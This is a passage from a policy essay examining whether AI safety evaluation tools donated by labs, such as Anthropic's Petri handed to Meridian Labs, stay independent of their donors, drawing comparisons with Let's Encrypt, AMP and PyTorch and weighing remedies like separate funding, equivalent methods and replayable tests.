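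### Let's Encrypt and free certificates

A website needs a certificate before a browser will open an encrypted connection to it without a warning. The certificate shows that whoever runs the site controls its web address. Until 2015 most owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it, so owners of small sites often went without.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates in late 2015 with backing from Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and others. Google, Amazon and Meta have also sponsored it. The process is automatic. The website's software requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, and the software puts the code at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it takes this as proof that the requester controls the domain and issues the certificate within seconds.

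The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020, when Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate. Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible, because browser makers were also pushing websites to change. From July 2018, for instance, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "not secure". Although this may resemble the pattern that critics fear, in which large firms raise a requirement and supply the tool for meeting it, Let's Encrypt also removed nearly all the running costs, whereas a start-up using a donated AI test must still pay for the computing. Let's Encrypt was serving 192 million websites on a budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents each.

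The firms that lost out were those selling basic certificates, because a free product did the same job. The sponsors' rivals got the same certificates as everyone else.

Dependence is a real problem, however. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted issuers combined, as Josh Aas and colleagues wrote that year. In early 2020 it discovered a fault in one of its checks that affected about 3 million certificates, 2.6% of those in use. Industry rules required it to cancel them within days. It cancelled about 1.7 million by the deadline but left more than a million in place, because cancelling them would have broken websites that still used them. An issuer with only a thousand customers could probably have contacted each of them by phone.

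A website can leave Let's Encrypt fairly easily, though. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the method for requesting certificates an open standard in 2019, and other issuers, including Google, now offer free certificates through it. To switch, the owner often only has to change a setting or two. Browsers accept a certificate from any issuer that meets their rules, so the site looks the same to its visitors after the switch.

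### Why some of these gifts turned out better than others

The table applies the five premises of the entrenchment argument to each case.

| Case | Adoption | Embedding | Persistence | Recognition | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA and the terrorism database | Wide | Slight for PhotoDNA, strong for the database | Other matching software exists, but few other lists | Growing under European rules | Not shown; small platforms' costs fell |
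| Accelerated Mobile Pages | Wide among news publishers | Strong | Weak once the search rule ended | Strong until 2021, from Google itself | Yes, for publishers with fast pages of their own |
| PyTorch | Very wide | Some | Strong for chip makers, weaker for users | None | A risk for chip makers, which the transfer reduced |
| Consent framework | Very wide | Strong | Strong, even after the rulings | From Google and advertisers, not from regulators | Unclear |
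| Let's Encrypt | Very wide | Slight | Weak | Equal for all trusted issuers | None |

All five tools spread widely, and large firms backed the best of them as well as the worst, so neither popularity nor corporate backing distinguishes the good outcomes from the bad. Moving a tool to a nonprofit isn't decisive either. It encouraged chip makers to invest in PyTorch, but it didn't help publishers who had to use AMP to appear in Google's row of news stories.

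The outcome depended largely on how much judgement the tool contained and whether people could get the same recognition without it. Let's Encrypt checks a fact, whether someone controls a web address, and browsers treat its competitors' certificates the same way. The terrorism database contains disputed judgements about what glorifies violence, and the consent framework contains disputed judgements about what counts as agreement. Users of both have trouble finding a substitute that others will accept. AMP caused much less trouble once Google began measuring speed directly, although its code was much the same.

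These five cases are all well-known successes, and including the hundreds of donated tools that nobody used would make adoption look far less automatic. Even among the five, only AMP came close to satisfying all five premises, because one company both wrote the tool and rewarded its use. Anthropic can't do that with Petri, which involves many judgements but isn't required by any published law. The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning could do it if it certified models using tests written by its own members. It could avoid AMP's mistake by stating what a model has to demonstrate and accepting any sound test that demonstrates it.

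## What makes a donated tool independent of its donor

Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit because it wanted people to see the tool's results as neutral. A donation alone doesn't make a tool independent, since a company can hand over the code and still pay the programmers, employ the person who approves changes or own the name. Independence is easier to judge by checking each of these facts separately.

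### Six things to check

| Part | What an outsider can look for | What a donor that kept it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A list of funders with dates and amounts | Threaten to stop paying |
| Code | The people who can approve changes and publish releases | Block a change that hurts its own models' scores |
| Roadmap | A charter that says who decides what comes next | Add tests for weaknesses it has already fixed |
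| Name | A written transfer of the trademark | Take the name back for its own version |
| Licence | Permission to copy and alter the tool | Stop unhappy users from leaving |
| Old versions | Earlier releases that anyone can still download | Move everyone to a new version overnight |

An open licence and an archive of old versions protect users who are willing to leave the official version. A start-up whose customers insist on the official version needs that version to be fair, which depends on who funds the tool and who controls its code, roadmap and name.

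Disclosing funding isn't hard. The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, with the donor, month and amount, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

A charter should also cover what happens if the steward closes. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a research fund of more than $10 million, run by an outside body, the Meridian Institute (a different organisation from Meridian Labs). The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The labs' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the money since, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. Nobody seems to have planned this change, but it left the fund without an outside administrator.

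### Petri at Meridian Labs

Petri does well on licensing and access to older versions, the two features that let users leave. SourceForge lists it under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell it. Meridian Labs keeps the code for version 2 on a separate branch, and PyPI (2026), from which programmers install such software, lists the first releases of version 3. An evaluator who dislikes the next version can stay on an older one for as long as it works with new models.

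The people named on Petri's releases include one with ties to the UK government and one with ties to Anthropic, the donor. JJ Allaire's PyPI account holds the packages for Petri, Bloom, Dish and Inspect, so he can publish new versions of all four, though others may be able to as well. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire wrote as a member of the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff. The release list names Kai Fronsdal, the first author of Anthropic's original version, as Petri's author. That list dates from April, before Anthropic announced the handover, and a package's author isn't necessarily the person who approves changes.

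Meridian Labs calls Petri a collaboration with the institute's Red Team, so a public body apparently has some say in the roadmap.

The changelog also gives some evidence of whose interests the new steward serves. In version 3.0.5, Meridian fixed a fault in the way the auditor invents tools for the target. Some services, including Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's for Grok, had rejected the auditor's requests, so anyone using those models as auditors would probably have had problems. The fix makes it easier to replace Claude in that role. Anthropic might well have made the same fix, but a neutral steward has to keep doing this kind of maintenance for every company's models.

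When Anthropic announced the handover, it named no funder, board or charter for Meridian and didn't say who owns the name Petri. *Customize judge*, part of the manual for Petri's older version, is still online under the Petri name. If Anthropic pays most of Meridian's bills, Meridian's staff might hesitate to add scenarios that make Claude look bad. This is only a possibility, and a list of funders like Epoch's would show whether Anthropic does.

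### Google's risk map, OpenAI's classifier and ROOST

Google's donation of its risk map is the clearest case of a donor giving up a tool's name. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) now calls it the Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map (CoSAI, 2025). Google kept the framework that the map's data came from, so it can develop its own version differently without confusing anyone.

Google also helps to fund the coalition, but OpenAI takes part too, and competitors tend to watch each other. In any case, a risk map may influence which dangers engineers look for, but it has no pass mark, so controlling one gives much less power over rivals than controlling a scored test.

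OpenAI has kept almost all control over gpt-oss-safeguard, but it can't stop people copying the model. OpenAI still maintains it, although ROOST helped prepare the release and supports developers who use it. If OpenAI stopped maintaining it, ROOST could distribute copies and retrain them, but it wouldn't have the expert judgments that OpenAI used in training.

ROOST controls its moderation programs, Osprey and Coop. In *ROOST*, Mozilla executives Surman and Bdeir say they want nonprofits that complement the big commercial labs and also "serve as a counterpoint" to them. Mozilla gave a small grant for the Columbia University research that became ROOST. Google and OpenAI have also given money, so ROOST is supposed to be a counterpoint to some of its own funders. That can work if ROOST could survive the loss of any single funder, which depends on how much each one gives and for how long.

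### Who writes Appia's specifications

The Appia Foundation may decide which tools count in an assessment, because its members write the criteria that assessors will check, though it doesn't steward a donated tool itself. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* defends this arrangement on the grounds that a large vendor working alone would probably have written a framework that suited itself, while a neutral host lets rivals work together without one of them controlling the outcome.

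The membership list partly supports that. Appia Foundation material groups the 13 founders by what they do. Six, including Siemens and Mastercard, use AI in industry, networks or payments. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, platforms or chips. Two others test or certify AI systems, or sell tools for doing so, and one is an insurer. Under ANSI's one-third limit, the suppliers' 31% share would be allowed, but the industrial users' 46% would not. This imbalance is healthier than a committee full of AI companies, because buyers generally want reliable evidence of safety. But the founders don't include Anthropic, any university, public body or charity, or any start-up that competes with OpenAI to build frontier models.

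Appia says it will form an advisory board to include academia, government and civil society. But Appia can ignore the board's advice, and Appia's members may have written much of the criteria before the board exists. Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member, tells its clients that joining early lets them shape the criteria, and that detailed specifications were due in August. Nemko sells AI assessments, so it gains if the criteria are demanding enough that companies need help meeting them. Such criteria would burden small developers even if OpenAI didn't intend it.

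The number of members also doesn't show how votes are divided. Appia has steering, general and contributor tiers, but its FAQ gives no fees or voting rules. The Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops its own assessment schemes, so who sits on that committee matters more than who is on the list of 13 members.

Another Linux Foundation project, the Agentic AI Foundation, shows how much membership tiers can matter. It manages the Model Context Protocol, whose donation Anthropic compares with Petri's. A gold membership costs $200,000, or 2% of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, and lets a company nominate someone for election to a shared board seat. A silver membership costs $10,000 and lets a company join the working groups but not nominate anyone for that seat. The technical committee that reviews new projects began with one representative from each of the eight platinum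 members.

That foundation also shows how a donor's design can survive a transfer. In October it accepted Open Responses, a common format for connecting software to AI models. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI donated the format and had modelled it on its own interface. Rivals may gain from the format, since customers can use it to leave OpenAI as well as to join it. Still, other companies have to adapt their services to the format, while OpenAI's already fit it.

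Appia could give outsiders more protection by copying openIDL, a Linux Foundation project for insurance data. Under openIDL's *06. Governance* rules, which draw on ANSI's, anyone with "a direct and material interest" may take part, have a position considered and appeal. Appia makes a narrower promise, to open its working groups to all members. A start-up would also need somebody to attend. OpenAI lists eight other standards and industry bodies that it participates in or helped to found. At a day a week each, Appia and those eight would take 18% of a ten-person company's working time.

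Appia's most useful idea for small firms is probably "evidence pass-through". If a model's developer has shown that the model meets the criteria, a company that builds on it can reuse that evidence and assess only its own part. A two-person firm that makes a scheduling assistant could save a lot of work. It would also have a new reason to choose a model that comes with this evidence, which OpenAI can produce more easily than a small open-weight developer can. Appia could reduce this effect by accepting evidence from anyone who tests an open-weight model competently, including a group of its users.

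### Separate money for tests and for definitions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed a stricter rule in a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They were responding to Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body, and compared such funding to that of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them.

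One proposal would separate three jobs. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for specifying what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing instruments through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The companies would have to commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

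Few people would mind if a drug company paid for more accurate thermometers, but people would object if it also paid the committee that decides what temperature counts as a fever. AI safety tests often combine measurement with setting the standard. MLCommons, the proposal's own example of an instrument builder, also chose AILuminate's list of hazards and set its grades.

Petri is just as mixed. The software that runs, saves and displays the conversations is an instrument. The 38 scoring dimensions look more like a specification, because they define what counts as bad behaviour. Users can replace them with definitions as short as one line, but Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that results are comparable only if the dimensions stay the same. A company that wants customers to compare its model with Claude therefore almost has to keep the defaults, while a researcher working alone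 can change them freely.

Some of the specification isn't written down. One dimension measures whether the target did something "concretely concerning or dangerous", and the judge model has to decide what counts. According to Petri's older manual, users should check a sample of transcripts by hand because judge models may interpret the criteria differently than intended. If a neutral body funded the wording but Claude interpreted it, a lab would still be helping to define safety. To avoid this, the neutral body would also have to pay people to score some transcripts, then choose a judge model whose scores agree with theirs.

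The organisation that takes over Petri could probably afford to write its own seeds and scoring dimensions. Suppose each of the 170 seeds took two days to write and test, and each of the 38 dimensions took a week. That comes to 530 working days, or about two and a half years of one person's time. At $200,000 a year, the work would cost roughly half a million dollars, plus the cost of human scoring. Companies could keep paying for the software, and Anthropic's engineers could keep improving it.

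Philanthropists have that kind of money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's donations at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. But it is hard to say whose money is neutral. The OpenAI Foundation, which is on the same list, gave nothing in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026, and its wealth comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy don't want any money generated by an AI company to influence the specifications. Under their rule, the foundation could pay for Petri's transcript viewer but not for the tool's definition of deception.

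### What other remedies would cost

Competing tools would reduce the harm if one of them favoured its donor, but they are expensive. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds its own evaluation tools, set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. That sum covers research as well as tools, but three organisations of that size would still need $33 million a year.

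Competition can also make tests worse. If developers may choose among several tools, each will choose the one that makes its model look best, and a toolmaker that wants more users may make its tests lenient. Credit ratings have the same problem when issuers choose the agency that rates them. Lenient tests would hurt the public more than rival developers, who could also choose a flattering tool. Letting the customer or regulator pick the tool, perhaps at random, would remove most of the incentive for leniency.

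A public body could instead hold a set of tests that it kept secret even from the software's donor. But a start-up that failed the tests couldn't check whether they were fair, and the body would need skilled staff. Founders Pledge says the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards in its mandate and that private nonprofits have stepped in to help, though it was raising money for those nonprofits when it said so. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

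Public funding without secrecy has been tried on a fairly modest scale. Inspect Evals is a library of tests that run on Inspect, and the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, RAND and the US government's testing centre have all used it. The UK institute contracted the nonprofit Arcadia Impact to maintain the library, as Jay, its head of technology and standards, explained. Yet in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* appeal, the maintainers asked donors for $50,000, a small sum for software with users like these, to keep going while they looked for other funding.

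Inspect Evals also shows that public money doesn't remove the leading labs' influence. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists the maintainers' criteria for choosing tests, and one is that a test comes from a credible source among "major labs or academic groups". This is a sensible way to avoid wasting time on bad tests, but it gives a test from Google an advantage over an equally good one from an unknown company. The library has since passed to another nonprofit, and according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* page, only pre-approved contributors may now submit code. Everyone else can copy the library, or report a problem and upload evidence of it, but they can't directly change the version that governments use.

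Expiry dates would stop people from using old test methods out of habit. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want a standards body to revise its methods regularly, to admit that its early results are provisional, and to certify a company's continuing process for testing instead of one model's score on one day. If a revision changes only the scoring, a developer can run a new judge over its saved Petri transcripts, but if it changes the scenarios, the developer has to run the conversations again. At a hypothetical $250,000 a model, that would cost a start-up comparing six models $1.5 million.

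Accepting equivalent methods is the most direct way to counter entrenchment. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, argues that the market needs a common basis for comparing assessments but doesn't need "one universal test". Someone still has to decide which methods are equivalent. A regulator could run the established test and the new one on the same dozen models, some known to misbehave, and accept the new test if it catches at least as many of the bad models without failing more of the good ones. The regulator should pay for this the first time, since otherwise a start-up with an unusual method has to pay to prove it while users of the established test pay nothing.

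### Tests that outsiders can replay

Even a neutral test is useful only if the developer runs it honestly. A lab could test one version of a model and sell another, or run 600 conversations and publish the best 500. Audrey Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders can inspect an open testing tool but can't confirm that the lab tested the version it sells or published all the results. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes three steps.

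The developer first publishes a hash of each model it releases. Unlike a PhotoDNA hash, this hash changes if anything in the model's files changes. The developer also runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output. It then carries out its published safety tests inside sealed hardware that records every transcript and certifies what ran. Finally, it deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party, which releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models are more dangerous in every respect that people track. After the release, anyone can repeat the tests and check whether the outputs match.

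Checking a Petri result would mean sending the auditor's recorded messages to the released copy of the model and comparing its replies with the original transcript. Anyone who distrusts Claude as a judge could rescore the same conversations with a different model. Before the release, cryptographic proofs could show that the model with the published hash produced certain answers.

The scheme would not show that the scenarios were fair or stop a lab from practising in private until it knew it would pass. The deposited copy would also need very good security. The scheme would depend on the suppliers of the sealed hardware too. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the supporters of TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed records of how AI software ran, which the Linux Foundation has taken on. A start-up might reasonably ask whether these companies have designed the records around their own products.

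Unlike most of these remedies, replay favours open-weight developers. Anyone who has downloaded a model can calculate its hash and repeat a test within hours, so the developer needs no deposit or schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to set up both. If customers began to ask for replayable results, smaller open-weight companies would have an advantage they usually lack, because they could offer better evidence.

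### The donors' reply

The labs can fairly answer that many of these tools might not exist without them. Petri came out of a fellowship programme that Anthropic ran. People elsewhere who could have written something similar were often short of money, as the appeal for $50,000 shows, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that industry can pay for and staff most of what is missing, but they think it can't supply a neutral organisation to bring everyone together.

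Donors also say they need the tools to be independent as much as anyone does. A good Petri score is worth little to Anthropic if customers think Anthropic arranged it. Giving up control can also bring in outside help. Meta found that chip makers became much more active on PyTorch after the transfer.

Both arguments are good reasons to accept the code but weaker reasons to trust the definitions inside it, because a donor benefits from looking neutral whether or not it is, and most customers can't tell the difference. Insurers have more reason to check. Dawson, whose company Armilla insures AI systems, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Those insurers had to pay if a product that passed the laboratory's tests burned a building down. AI insurers would likewise lose money if a test was too lenient, and they would lose business if it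 wrongly failed safe products from small firms. Armilla is one of the 13 founding members of Appia.
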